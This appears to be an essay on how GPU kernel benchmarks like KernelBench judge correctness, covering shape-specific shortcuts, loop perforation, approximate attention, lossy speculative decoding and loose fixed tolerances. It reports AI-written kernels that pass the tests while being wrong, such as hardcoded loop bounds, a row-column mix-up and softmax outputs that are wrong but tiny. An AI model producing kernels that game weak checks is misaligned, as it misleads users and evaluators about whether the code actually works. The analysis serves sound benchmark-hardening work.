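*KernelBench-Verified* accepts kernels that work only for the tested tensor shapes but rejects those that work only for the tested values. Its hidden tests therefore change the values and keep the shapes.

The best GPU code often depends on exact sizes. In one task, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop over 64 channels, the number in the test. Because the count is fixed at compile time, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate results in registers, the GPU's fastest storage. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Both judges called it a hack because it would ignore any channels after the 64th, but the researchers overruled them because programmers routinely write kernels this way.

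They also overruled the judges on a kernel for a vision model, which ran 1.7 times as fast as its baseline. The kernel's loop stops at 128 because the test uses model vectors of that length. The model class accepts other lengths and defaults to 512. With the default, the kernel would add up only the first quarter of each dot product and return a wrong answer with no error message.

A practical reason to treat shapes and values differently is that shapes are faster to check. A program can check a tensor's shape with a couple of comparisons, but to check its values it has to read the data, which may take as much time as the shortcut saves. A kernel that depends on a shape can therefore reject other shapes or switch to general code with little overhead. The vision kernel does neither, so its only justification is that the task fixes the length at 128.

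The distinction breaks down in other cases. The triangular product depends on values, because it uses the fact that half the entries are zero. The paper allows for this, since its hidden tests leave zeros unchanged to preserve triangular and sparse patterns. The ReLU kernel, meanwhile, used the shape to decide when to return a wrong answer. A better question is whether the specification or the code itself guarantees the property that makes the shortcut correct:

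| Shortcut | What must be true | What guarantees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the lower half of a triangular product | PyTorch sets that half to zero | The task |
| Return the input of a ReLU | No input is negative | Nothing, because the code checks only the shape |
| Stop a cumulative product at 0 | The rest of the row is finite | Nothing, unless the specification excludes NaN and infinity |
| Stop a loop at 128 | Vectors have at most 128 entries | The test configuration, but not the model class |

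Testers who want general code have to change both the values and the shapes, because changing only the values would miss the loop that stops at 128, and changing only the shapes would miss the ReLU kernel.

### Loop perforation

The kernels so far were meant to return the exact answer, up to rounding. Other methods introduce additional errors by design. One of the simplest is loop perforation, which Sidiroglou, Misailovic and colleagues studied in *Managing Performance vs. Accuracy Trade-offs With Loop Perforation* (2011). Their compiler changes a loop so that it runs only some of its iterations, for example every second or every fourth one.

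Perforation works when the skipped steps are largely redundant. The video encoder x264 looks for a block in an earlier frame that resembles the current block and stores only the difference between the two. With perforation, it compares fewer blocks and fewer pixels per block. It may choose a worse match, but it still stores the difference from the match it chose, so the video usually remains usable, with a larger file or a slightly worse picture.

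The user supplies a measure of output quality and a limit on the error. The program's output is first reduced to a set of numbers o₁, …, oₘ, such as the prices that a financial program computes. If the perforated program gives ô₁, …, ôₘ, the error is

error = (1/m) × Σ wᵢ |(oᵢ − ôᵢ) / oᵢ|

where the weight wᵢ reflects how much the i-th number matters. For an image search, the error is the share of the original results that are missing, so finding 9 of the original 10 images gives an error of 0.1. In a program that tracks a person's movements, the torso counts for more than the forearms.

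The system then perforates one loop at a time, at several rates, and runs the program on sample inputs. It discards any change that crashes the program, slows it down, causes a memory error or exceeds the error limit. Finally, it tries combinations of the remaining changes. A good combination often more than doubled a program's speed with an error below 10%.

Sidiroglou and colleagues also ran the chosen versions on new inputs. The table shows their results with an error limit of 5%:

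| Program | Speedup on sample inputs | Error | Speedup on new inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video encoding | 2.66× | 5% | 2.53× | 6.08% |
| Body tracking | 6.32× | 4.36% | 4.93× | 6.12% |
| Pricing swaptions (options on interest-rate swaps) | 5.08× | 1% | 5.05× | 0.2% |
| Image search | 1.03× | 4% | 1.02× | 0.23% |
| Chip layout | 1.18× | 4.43% | 1.14× | 4.38% |
| Pricing stock options | 33× | 0% | 28.9× | 0% |
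| Clustering | 5.51× | 0.54% | 4.87× | 1.71% |

Two of the seven programs exceeded the limit on new inputs, so the limit is an estimate from the samples rather than a guarantee. The error is also an average, so a program that outputs 100 equally weighted numbers and gets one 100% wrong has an error of only 1%. The 33× speedup with no error suggests that the loop was repeating work that never changed the output, so skipping it would be safe and not an approximation.

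The clustering program's standard test data consisted of uniformly random points. Every grouping of these points got the same score, and so did returning no clusters. The researchers replaced the random points with more realistic data.

### Searching for programs with a set tolerance

*Stochastic optimization of floating-point programs with tunable precision* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2014) describes an automatic optimizer that lets the user set how much error to allow. It makes random changes to a program's machine instructions and scores each version on its speed and on any error above the user's limit. The search found versions of functions in Intel's handwritten numerical library that were up to 6 times as fast as the originals. It also made a physics simulation and a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, more than 30% faster overall.

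The exponential function is a good example of how a larger allowance makes shorter programs possible. Software often writes eˣ as 2ᵏ × eʳ, where k is a whole number and r lies between about −0.347 and 0.347. It then approximates eʳ with a polynomial such as 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6. The table shows the largest error for three lengths of this polynomial:

| Last term | Largest relative error | Strictest relative tolerance it passes |
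|---|---|---|
| r²/2 | 0.009 | 10⁻² |
| r³/6 | 0.0008 | 10⁻³ |
| r⁴/24 | 0.00006 | 10⁻⁴ |

Each extra term adds a multiplication and an addition, so a search that rewards speed also rewards dropping terms until the error almost reaches the allowed limit. Even for an fp32 task, KernelBench's original tolerance of 10⁻² would accept the polynomial that ends at r²/2, whose error is about 150,000 times the fp32 unit roundoff.

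Such a search can also accept programs that have large errors on inputs it didn't test. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken could not prove error bounds for most of their new programs, so they ran another random search for the inputs that caused the largest errors. This gives stronger evidence than a fixed set of test inputs, but it is not a proof.

### When an approximation is an optimization

Both of these methods let the user decide how much error is acceptable. This suggests that, in general, an approximation is an optimization when its author states the error and bounds it on the inputs that matter, and the people who rely on the result accept that error.

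Declaring an approximate function's error matters because errors combine. An engineer who knows that an exponential is accurate to 0.9% can decide whether a formula that uses it ten times will be accurate enough. Without that figure, the engineer will probably assume fp32 accuracy and, if the formula's result is too inaccurate, look for the cause somewhere else.

The error bound has to cover the inputs that users will actually supply, as the results for video encoding and body tracking show. Knowing the average error may not be enough. If the outputs are drug doses, for example, a user needs to know the largest error.

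An approximation within a benchmark's tolerance still needs the user's agreement, because the benchmark's author may have chosen a wide tolerance to allow for harmless rounding differences. The softmax kernels that Agarwal and colleagues caught were within the tolerance, but nobody who needed a softmax would have accepted them. An approximation can also fail after users have accepted it, as happened with an approximate method for choosing the most likely words in a deployed language model.

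### Approximate attention

FlashAttention computes attention exactly, apart from rounding, but the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the number of tokens. Researchers have proposed many approximate methods that avoid this growth.

One approach is to let each token attend only to its nearest neighbors. With 1,024 tokens and a window of 128, the kernel computes an eighth of the scores. Suppose that the tokens outside the window would have received a fraction δ of the attention weight. The exact output is then

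(1 − δ) × (average inside the window) + δ × (average outside the window)

while the approximate output is just the average inside the window. The error is δ times the difference between the two averages. If δ is 0.01, the error is usually small, but if an important word lies far back in the text, δ may be 0.9. A kernel cannot find δ without computing the scores it was trying to skip, so it cannot check its own error cheaply.

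Another approach replaces softmax with a simpler function so that the kernel can regroup the multiplication. Without softmax, (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV), and KᵀV has only d × d entries. For N = 1,024 and d = 64, the regrouped version needs about a sixteenth as many multiplications. The regrouping is mathematically exact, so all the error comes from replacing softmax.

Reducing arithmetic does not always make a program faster. When Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention, they noted that many approximate attention methods were no faster than standard attention in practice, because they reduced the arithmetic but not the memory traffic. A user of one of those methods would have accepted an error without getting a speedup.

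Whether a method counts as approximate also depends on how the model was trained. If developers trained it with a 128-token window, a windowed kernel computes exactly what the model specifies, and switching to full attention would change the model. If they trained it with full attention, switching to a window changes the model, and they need to measure the effect on its output.

### Speculative decoding

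A language model normally needs a full run for each token it generates. Speculative decoding speeds this up by having a small draft model guess several tokens ahead. The large target model then checks all the guesses in one run. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) made one language model 2 to 3 times as fast this way without changing the distribution of its output.

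Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives to token x, and q(x) the probability from the draft model. After the draft model proposes x, the method accepts it with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

If it rejects x, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q), so it can only pick tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely.

Suppose there are three possible tokens, A, B and C, with target probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and draft probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The draft model proposes A too often, so the method accepts A only 5/7 of the time. It always accepts B and C. The accepted proposals contribute 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of a rejection, after which the method picks B or C with equal probability, adding 0.1 to each. The totals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are exactly the target probabilities.

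The same argument works for any p and q. Accepted proposals contribute the smaller of p and q, and replacements contribute the rest of p. A bad draft model causes more rejections and reduces speed, but does not change the output distribution.

Exact speculative decoding preserves the original model's output probabilities, but two runs may produce different texts, as two runs of the original model would. It still meets the specification, which for a program that picks its output at random is a set of probabilities.

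Relaxed versions accept more guesses. *Hibana* (2026), a system for running models on devices whose processors share one memory, uses the rule min(1, eˢ × p/q) for some tokens, which is exact when s = 0. The table shows this rule applied to all three tokens in the example, along with a rule that accepts any guess whose target probability is at least half that of the most likely token.

| Rule | A | B | C | Chance of rejection |
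|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (s = 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Relaxed, s = 0.2 | 0.611 | 0.245 | 0.145 | 9% |
| Relaxed, s = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Accept any likely token | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0 | 10% |

At s = 0.5 the method accepts every guess, so the output follows the draft model. *DIVERSED* (2026) presents a theorem that fewer rejections necessarily mean a larger departure from the target distribution, because the output can differ from the draft model's only when a guess is rejected. If the draft and target probabilities differ by 0.2 in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences), the rejection rate plus the remaining error must be at least 0.2.

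Under the relaxed rule, no token becomes more than eˢ times as likely as under the target model, which is 1.65 times for s = 0.5. According to *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026), this cap protects quality. On a set of programming problems, methods with the cap solved 75% to 76%, compared with 50% to 66% for versions that blended the two models without it. But the cap applies to each token separately. At s = 0.5, a particular 100-token text could become e⁵⁰ times as likely, so the cap guarantees very little about a whole answer.

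Rules that accept any likely token never output unlikely ones, and excluding unlikely tokens can improve a model's answers even without speculative decoding. A fair baseline therefore also prevents the target model from choosing unlikely tokens. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* made this comparison on a set of math problems with EAGLE-3, a widely used drafting method. Exact decoding got 73.2% of the problems right at 140 tokens per second. Typical acceptance, one of these rules, got 69.8% right at 163 tokens per second. Exact decoding with unlikely tokens excluded got 76.1% right at 140 tokens per second.

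Accepting more tokens per run may not even save time. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared five relaxed rules with exact decoding on six sets of tasks and twelve pairs of models. At their loosest settings, the rules accepted 1.34 times as many guesses per run on average, but the outputs were 1.54 times as long, mostly because the models reasoned for longer before answering. For example, a 1,000-token output at 3 tokens per run takes about 333 runs, while a 1,500-token output at 4 tokens per run takes 375.

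The average is misleading because a few extreme cases raise it. The median answer was only 8% longer, and the median number of runs fell by 7%. But in 114 of the 360 combinations of rule, models and tasks, the relaxed rule needed more runs than exact decoding. Accuracy fell by at least two percentage points in 198 of the 300 combinations that had a right answer to check. In one of the worst combinations, the rule reduced the number of runs by 56%, but the share of programming problems solved fell from 58% to 2%.

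By these standards, the evidence for *Hibana* is promising but incomplete. At s = 0.5, it accepted 26% to 43% more tokens per run with no clear loss of accuracy, but the speedup for a user also depends on how long the answers are. The approximation is at least explicit in the setting s, which a user can set to 0 to get the target model's own distribution.

Relaxation can work when it stays close to the target model. One rule that Wang and colleagues tested sometimes rejects guesses that exact decoding would accept, but on average it used 14% fewer runs than exact decoding, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

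## Why a fixed tolerance passes wrong kernels and rejects right ones

Most kernel benchmarks set a tolerance without specifying how much error a user would accept. KernelBench originally used 10⁻² for every task, and newer versions tighten it to 10⁻⁴ only for fp32 tasks. In this section, "a tolerance of 10⁻²" means that atol and rtol are both 10⁻².

The error of a correct kernel depends on the operation, the length of its sums and the data. A fixed tolerance ignores these factors, so it is too wide for some tasks and too narrow for others, and it can be both for the same kernel on different inputs.

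### When zeros pass

A kernel that returns only zeros has an error equal to the size of the correct output, so it passes if every correct output is smaller than atol / (1 − rtol). That threshold is 0.0101 when both tolerances are 10⁻² and 0.0001 when both are 10⁻⁴. The tolerance is vacuous for outputs this small.

KernelBench's softmax task has rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row sum to 1, so they average about 0.0000025. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the largest output is only about 1.6 times the average. With such inputs, a kernel that returns all zeros passes at a tolerance of 10⁻² once the rows are longer than about 160 numbers, and at 10⁻⁴ once they are longer than about 15,800. On KernelBench's rows, it would also pass PyTorch's default test, because that test's absolute tolerance of 0.00001 is more than twice the largest correct output.

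Agarwal and colleagues checked the first 60 level 1 tasks and found four on which zeros pass:

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 10⁻⁴ (fp32) | Zeros pass at 10⁻² (bf16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius normalization | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| L2 normalization | 0.0068 | no | yes |

The minimum of many random numbers between 0 and 1 is close to 0. The two normalizations also produce small outputs, because they divide each number by the length of a long vector.

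Two wrong softmax kernels passed this way in Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments, which all ran in bf16 and so used a tolerance of 10⁻². The first, with a speedup of 1.741×, split each row into 384 pieces of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each piece separately, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. Every output was hundreds of times too large, but the outputs were only around 0.001, so the errors were within the tolerance. They considered this kernel their best result for two days. It would have failed at the newer fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

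The second was the 283× kernel that filled in 0.3% of its output. Its rows summed to 0.0026, and it would probably have passed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ too. Checking that each row sums to 1 shows that both kernels are wrong.

The mistake is easy to repeat. Agarwal and colleagues later built their own benchmark of 12 kernels from recommender systems. In their first draft, the largest correct output of one task was 0.0125, only 1.25 times the bf16 tolerance. After they changed the starting values, the largest output of every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

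METR had already removed some of these tasks in February 2025, when it adapted KernelBench for its own study. It removed 45 of the 250 tasks at levels 1 to 3, although Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the number as 43. One filter removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. The better reason for this filter is that a kernel returning only zeros would pass those tasks. METR's reason was that rounding errors would probably dominate at that size, but in floating point, rounding errors usually shrink along with the numbers.

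Other filters removed tasks whose outputs barely changed between random inputs, because a kernel could pass by returning a stored answer. They also removed tasks whose outputs were nearly uniform along one axis of the tensor. METR repaired some tasks as well, for example by varying the model's weights.

The Stanford lab made its own repairs in KernelBench v0.1. At level 1, it fixed tasks that multiplied their inputs by constants so small that the outputs were close to zero. It also replaced a cosine-similarity loss and the product of a list of numbers with other operations. At level 2, it reordered steps that canceled each other out, such as a softmax after an average over the whole input, which always returned 1. At level 3, it changed recurrent networks to take their state as an input and return it as an output.

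The same release enlarged the level 1 and 2 tasks so that each takes 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100, because kernel launch time had dominated the shortest ones. The ReLU task went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The change made the timings more reliable, but it may have weakened the correctness check, because the softmax task now has the same shape as the enlarged ReLU task, and longer softmax rows have smaller outputs.

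### When an average hides the mistake

Even when an output is much larger than the tolerance, checking it may reveal little about whether the kernel is right. One level 1 task computes a hinge loss, which measures how badly predictions disagree with their targets. The predictions are a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix of random numbers p between 0 and 1, and each column has a random target t, either 1 or −1. The reference computes max(0, 1 − pt) for every entry and returns the average, a single number.

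Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that multiplies each row by a target instead of each column. For example, suppose the targets are 1 and −1 and the rows of predictions are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The reference computes (1, 1) for the first row and (0, 2) for the second, so the loss is 1. The kernel computes (1, 1) and (2, 2), so its loss is 1.5.

On the benchmark's random inputs, the rows and columns are statistically alike. Both programs average about a billion terms with the same mix of targets, so by the law of large numbers they give almost the same answer. The typical difference is about 0.00001, while the allowance at a tolerance of 10⁻³ is about 0.002, so the kernel would pass easily even at 10⁻⁴. It ran 8.3 times as fast as the baseline. It also passed all four input sets in *KernelBench-Verified*, because multiplying every input by the same number keeps the rows and columns alike.

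The average also hardly depends on the random draw. On the standard inputs the loss is about 1, give or take 0.003, so a kernel that always returned 1 would have passed at KernelBench's original tolerance. METR noticed this problem with losses and averages over large inputs, and fixed some of those tasks by randomizing the variance of the inputs. That stops a kernel from passing with a stored answer, but it would not reveal a mix-up between rows and columns. A better test would give some rows much larger predictions than others.

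### Measuring what the check misses

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, measured how many faults KernelBench's check misses. They used mutation analysis, which plants small faults in correct programs and counts how many a check detects. The study had five steps:

1. A language model wrote a plain CUDA kernel for each of 188 KernelBench tasks, and an automated test compared it with the PyTorch reference. The researchers could not plant faults in PyTorch's own kernels, because many of them come from closed libraries.
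2. A set of 124 rules changed one place in the code at a time, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. This produced 10,303 faulty kernels.
3. The researchers removed kernels that did not compile, duplicates, and changes that had no effect. This left 8,253.
4. For each remaining kernel, they looked for an input on which the faulty kernel fails and the correct one passes. They found one for 7,384 kernels and excluded the others from the score.
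5. They ran KernelBench's check on those 7,384 kernels, with five random inputs from each task's own generator and the original tolerance of 10⁻².

The check missed 1,248 faults, or 16.9%. The table gives the results by type of fault, with the number missed calculated from the reported percentages:

| Type of fault | Example | Planted | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Divide instead of multiply | 3,349 | 291 | 8.7% |
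| Indexing | Swap two axes | 749 | 108 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Pick the wrong one of two equal maxima | 858 | 128 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Drop the last, partly filled block | 1,735 | 397 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Remove a point where threads wait for each other | 400 | 111 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Add up in fp16 instead of fp32 | 271 | 213 | 78.6% |

Most of the missed precision faults come from one rule, which stores a result through fp16. The check missed 169 of the 183 faults from this rule (92%) and 44 of the other 88 precision faults. The fp16 misses are expected because the original tolerance deliberately left room for changes of precision. The newer fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would catch many of them. But even at 10⁻², each of these kernels fails on some valid input.

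Precision faults make up only a sixth of the misses, and a stricter tolerance would not catch many of the others. Tests often miss boundary faults because the test shapes divide evenly into blocks, so the code for leftover elements never runs. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes a softmax kernel that fills the unused slots in the last block with 0 instead of minus infinity. Suppose a block has four slots and a row has three scores, all 0. Each output should be 1/3, but the empty slot adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum, so the kernel returns 1/4. If the row length is a multiple of the block size, there are no empty slots and the kernel is correct. The kernel failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen shapes and on none of 10 regular ones.

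That paper also lists a GELU kernel without its factor of 0.5 among the faults that the usual check accepts. This seems unlikely for KernelBench, because the kernel's outputs are twice the correct values and would fail a tolerance of 10⁻² wherever the correct output is above about 0.01.

Other faults go undetected because of the input range. Deleting a ReLU changes nothing when every input is positive, so drawing more inputs from the same range will not reveal the deletion. Du and colleagues therefore expect extra random trials to miss the same faults.

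The size of the outputs matters too. The tolerance hid 28 faults in softmax and 9 in log-softmax, which has nearly the same code. Log-softmax outputs are around −13 for rows of 393,216 numbers, so a tolerance of 10⁻² is a meaningful test for them. The check missed fewer than 10% of the faults on half of the tasks, but 40% to 73% on the worst ones, mostly transposed convolutions and long sums.

Du and colleagues repeated the study on 48 complete neural networks, and the check missed at least 17.3% of the faults that some input was known to expose. They searched for such inputs less thoroughly than in the smaller tasks, so they also counted faults that no known input exposed. By that count, 43.0% survived the check, compared with 25.7% for the smaller tasks. In VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, 90% survived, but only 11% did in ResNet-18, which normalizes its intermediate results often.

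The researchers conclude that long, uniform chains of layers hide faults. Tolerances too loose to reject wrong outputs may be part of the explanation, since *KernelBench-Verified* found that many of the benchmark's deep networks, when untrained, produce outputs close to fp32 rounding noise.

The planted faults come from rules applied to simple kernels, so the 16.9% does not measure how often a generated kernel that passes is wrong. As a rough test of realism, the researchers had a language model write 60 heavily optimized kernels. Three were wrong. One did not compile, one crashed on a misaligned memory access, and one returned wrong values from a matrix multiplication fused with GroupNorm. The last two fit the types in the table, but two bugs are too few to show that the mix of planted faults is realistic.

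### When correct kernels fail

Testing with larger and more varied inputs to catch these misses also makes correct kernels disagree. Suppose a program adds 10,000,000, 0.4 and −10,000,000 in fp32. Adding from left to right gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 10,000,000. Adding the two large numbers first gives 0.4. Both programs are correct under a plan that doesn't specify the order, but their results differ by 0.4, and the allowance at 10⁻² is only 0.014.

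Dividing all three numbers by 10,000,000 leads to the same roundings, but the results are then 0 and 0.00000004, and their difference is well within the absolute tolerance. If the original numbers were all positive, the sum would be about 20,000,000 and the allowance would be 200,000. The problem arises when large terms nearly cancel, because the rounding error depends on the size of the terms while the allowance depends on the size of the result.

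Du and colleagues found the same pattern in sums of 4,096 terms. A correct kernel exceeded the tolerance of 10⁻² when inputs of mixed sign were scaled up by more than 300, but stayed within it at much larger scales when the inputs all had the same sign. When they rebuilt a published recipe for random testing, which varies the magnitude of the inputs by a factor of a million, it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

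A single kernel may need very different tolerances for different inputs. Shi studied the backward pass of RMSNorm in bf16 by emulating correct kernels that add numbers in different orders. For each of several kinds of input, Shi recorded the smallest tolerance that accepted every run. Against a PyTorch reference, normally distributed inputs needed 0.00625. Rows whose mean square was close to ε, the tiny constant that RMSNorm adds to avoid dividing by zero, needed 0.125, which is 20 times as large, because the division magnifies earlier rounding errors in those rows.

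A tester who uses a tolerance of 0.125 everywhere accepts an error of 0.25 in an output of 1, and one who uses 0.00625 rejects correct kernels. The choice of reference also matters, because when Shi compared the kernels with a float64 reference, a different kind of input was hardest.

A low-precision reference can be less accurate than the kernel being tested. On the RMSNorm gradient, for example, PyTorch was 24% off and Liger-Kernel was almost exact. Shi compared correct kernels from Liger-Kernel, Unsloth (a library for adapting language models) and vLLM (a system for running them) with PyTorch in the same format. Shi also planted faults in each library's kernels and counted a fault as caught only if the correct kernel passed on the same input.

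| Library | Correct runs rejected at 10⁻² | Faults caught at 10⁻² | Correct runs rejected by PyTorch's defaults | Faults caught by PyTorch's defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liger-Kernel | 0.2% | 26 of 53 | 24.0% | 40 of 53 |
| Unsloth | 0.1% | 19 of 27 | 22.6% | 19 of 27 |
| vLLM | 42.3% | 31 of 44 | 100% | 0 of 44 |

The vLLM kernels process a sequence step by step and carry a state from each step to the next. For these kernels, PyTorch's default tolerances rejected every correct run, so they could not distinguish a faulty kernel from a correct one. At a tolerance of 10⁻², the check still rejected two in five correct runs and missed 13 of the 44 faults.

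No tolerance works for two of KernelBench's complete networks. One is based on Mamba2, a model that carries a state through a sequence. It exponentiates running sums of random parameters, and its outputs reach 10²⁰. The other, a version of the image network U-Net, feeds the outputs of a softmax into batch normalization, which subtracts an average and divides by the spread. If the softmax outputs are nearly equal, the normalization magnifies their rounding errors.

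Du and colleagues ran the PyTorch references for the Mamba2 and U-Net tasks in fp32 and in fp64. The fp32 and fp64 outputs differed by more than the tolerance of 10⁻² in 352 places for Mamba2 and in 9,379 places for U-Net, where the largest difference was 0.74. A kernel may still pass if it uses the same library routines as PyTorch in the same order, because it then makes the same rounding errors. A more accurate kernel would probably fail. *KernelBench-Verified* kept both tasks because it filtered out only references that returned NaN or infinity.

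### Why a stricter tolerance can mislead

Changing the tolerance also changes which tasks count toward the average speedup. *KernelBench-Verified* scored the same kernels at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. The table shows level 1, where the change had the largest effect. The last column gives the estimated mean speedup on the tasks that counted only at 10⁻³, assuming that the same kernel represented each remaining task at both tolerances.

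| Model | Solved at 10⁻³ | Speedup | Solved at 10⁻⁴ | Speedup | Speedup on dropped tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 0.90× | 83% | 1.25× | 0.16× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.85× | 83% | 0.85× | none dropped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 0.46× | 71% | 0.85× | 0.07× |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 0.32× | 72% | 0.64× | 0.04× |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 0.29× | 73% | 0.57× | 0.04× |

The 16 kernels that GPT-5.5 lost must have averaged about 0.16× PyTorch's speed, or about six times slower. Without them, GPT-5.5 appears to beat PyTorch. Claude Opus 4.7 moves from fifth place among the seven models to a tie for second.

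The paper attributes the rejections to rounding errors in long sums, but some of the rejected kernels may be poor. A kernel that adds up a long row one number at a time is slow on a GPU and less accurate than one that adds in pairs. The stricter test correctly rejects such a kernel, and leaving the failure out of the average is a mistake.

KernelBench's own score, fast_p, avoids this problem because it divides by the total number of tasks, so a stricter test cannot raise it. METR averaged speedups but counted a task as 1× if no attempt beat the reference. Rejecting a slow kernel could not raise that average either, but the average also did not show how slow the kernel was.

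Comparisons between studies are harder because they use different tolerances:

| Study | Tolerance in its tests |
|---|---|
| METR, February 2025 | absolute tolerance of 10⁻² |
| *KernelBench-Verified*, July 2026 | 10⁻³ for fp32 and 10⁻² for bf16, with 10⁻⁴ for comparison |
| Agarwal and colleagues, September 2026 | 10⁻², because all tasks ran in bf16 |
| Du and colleagues, September 2026 | 10⁻² for the official check |

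*KernelBench-Verified* describes its tolerance of 10⁻³ as looser than KernelBench's default, while Du and colleagues call the same value tighter. Both are right, because the first compares it with the newer fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and the second with the original 10⁻². *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) gives KernelBench's tolerances as atol = 0.00001 and rtol = 0.01, which match neither version. Even with those values, an all-zero output would pass the softmax task.

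In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) tested both versions on 2,638 kernels that a public kernel-writing system had accepted. The original tolerance accepted 93.7% of them and the newer version 84.6%. Shah and Shrestha also ran stricter tests, which included unusual inputs and other shapes. Of the kernels that failed those tests, 1,487 had passed at the original tolerance and 1,263 still passed at the newer one, so making the fp32 tolerance 100 times stricter removed only 15% of the 1,487.

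Many of the remaining disagreements concern NaN and infinity, which some users may not care about. Others are harder to excuse, such as an RMSNorm kernel that returned NaN when its input was a million, an ordinary fp32 number. It passed at both tolerances because the standard test never used such an input.

A stricter tolerance also rejects more correct kernels. Shi tried 400 ways of tuning a tolerance on Liger-Kernel, some with a separate value for each operation or each output. Of the settings that rejected at most 1% of correct runs on every group of inputs, the best caught 31 of the 53 planted faults. With that limit raised to 10%, the best caught 42. Any setting that caught 50 faults rejected at least 12% of the correct runs on ordinary inputs and 35% on rows with a mean square or variance close to ε.

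A tuned tolerance may also stop working when the inputs change. Shi chose a tolerance for each library that raised few false alarms on the original inputs, then tested inputs with magnitudes from a thousandth to a thousand times the usual. These tolerances rejected 29% of correct runs. They rejected almost none on tiny inputs, but only because the absolute tolerance was larger than most of the outputs, so badly wrong outputs would also have passed.

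### How developers choose tolerances

PyTorch's default tolerances depend on the number format and, as drisspg (2025) explains in a blog post, allow only for rounding error. Developers often replace them with wider ones. Sarkar compared hand-picked absolute tolerances with the errors that correct kernels made and found that the typical tolerance was 100 to 200 times larger than necessary. For attention in fp16, the tolerance was 0.05, about 2,000 times the 0.000023 that would have been enough. Those figures come from one GPU model and a limited set of inputs, so correct kernels might need wider tolerances on other GPUs or inputs.

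Sarkar then replaced the hand-picked values with tolerances based on the measured errors. The share of faulty runs detected rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, and false alarms rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 correct runs.

Tolerances also tend to grow over time. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries for changes to test tolerances and found 125 apparent loosenings and 70 apparent tightenings. After checking a sample by hand and correcting for mistakes in the search, Shi estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One reason may be that a test interrupts a developer's work immediately when it rejects a correct kernel, which a wider tolerance fixes, but not when it passes a faulty one.

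Some tests have tolerances so wide that they check almost nothing. Liger-Kernel has a bf16 test of SwiGLU, a layer used in language models, with an absolute tolerance of 10,000. A kernel could return zeros wherever the correct output is below 10,000 in magnitude and still pass. Tests of mixture-of-experts layers in AMD's aiter library used a tolerance of 100, and a contributor has proposed replacing it with a value that depends on the number format and the length of the sums.

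A bug in vLLM suggests that the tolerance is only part of the problem. One of vLLM's Mamba2 kernels read from the wrong place in memory when a sequence with an existing state began partway through a block of work. Most of the tests set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5, which lets a kernel return 0 where the answer is 1. The tests also compared only one channel of one output head and left out some bf16 cases.

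Shi ran the faulty kernel on inputs that triggered the bug and compared the full output. In 75 of 80 runs, the error exceeded the old test's tolerance. Even a very loose tolerance could have revealed the bug if the test had checked the right inputs and outputs. The developers fixed the kernel and reduced the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01, but a second fault in the same code remained until a later release.

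## Checks that replace the fixed tolerance

The proposed replacements for a fixed tolerance range from a one-line calculation about the running time to a machine-checked proof. The stronger ones usually require more from the tester, such as a trusted kernel, a precision plan or a formal specification.

Most published detection rates come from the people who built the checks, who often tested them on faults they had planted themselves. In two cases another group rebuilt and tested a check, and both times the check rejected many more correct kernels than originally reported.

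### Physical and structural tests

The easiest check needs only the kernel's running time and the GPU's data sheet. A kernel cannot finish before the GPU has done the arithmetic and moved the data, so the longer of those two times is a lower limit on its running time. For the product of two 4096 × 4096 bf16 matrices on an H100, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab put that limit at 0.138 ms, the time for the arithmetic. If a kernel finishes sooner, something is wrong. The limit assumes that the matrix units are never idle and that each matrix crosses the memory bus once, so real kernels are slower. The lab therefore treats even a time close to the limit as a reason to investigate.

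On its own, this check catches only extreme cases. The lab reports that PyTorch takes 3.81 ms for KernelBench's square matrix multiplication in fp32, so a fake kernel could be 27 times as fast and still take longer than 0.138 ms. A limit for the format the task specifies is more useful. The H100's ordinary cores peak at about 67 trillion fp32 operations per second, slightly above Hazy Research's figure of 60 trillion. The arithmetic therefore takes at least 2.05 ms, and a plain fp32 kernel can be at most 1.9 times as fast as PyTorch. A larger speedup means that the kernel used the matrix units or a method like Strassen's that needs fewer multiplications, and a tester who requires fp32 would want to know which.

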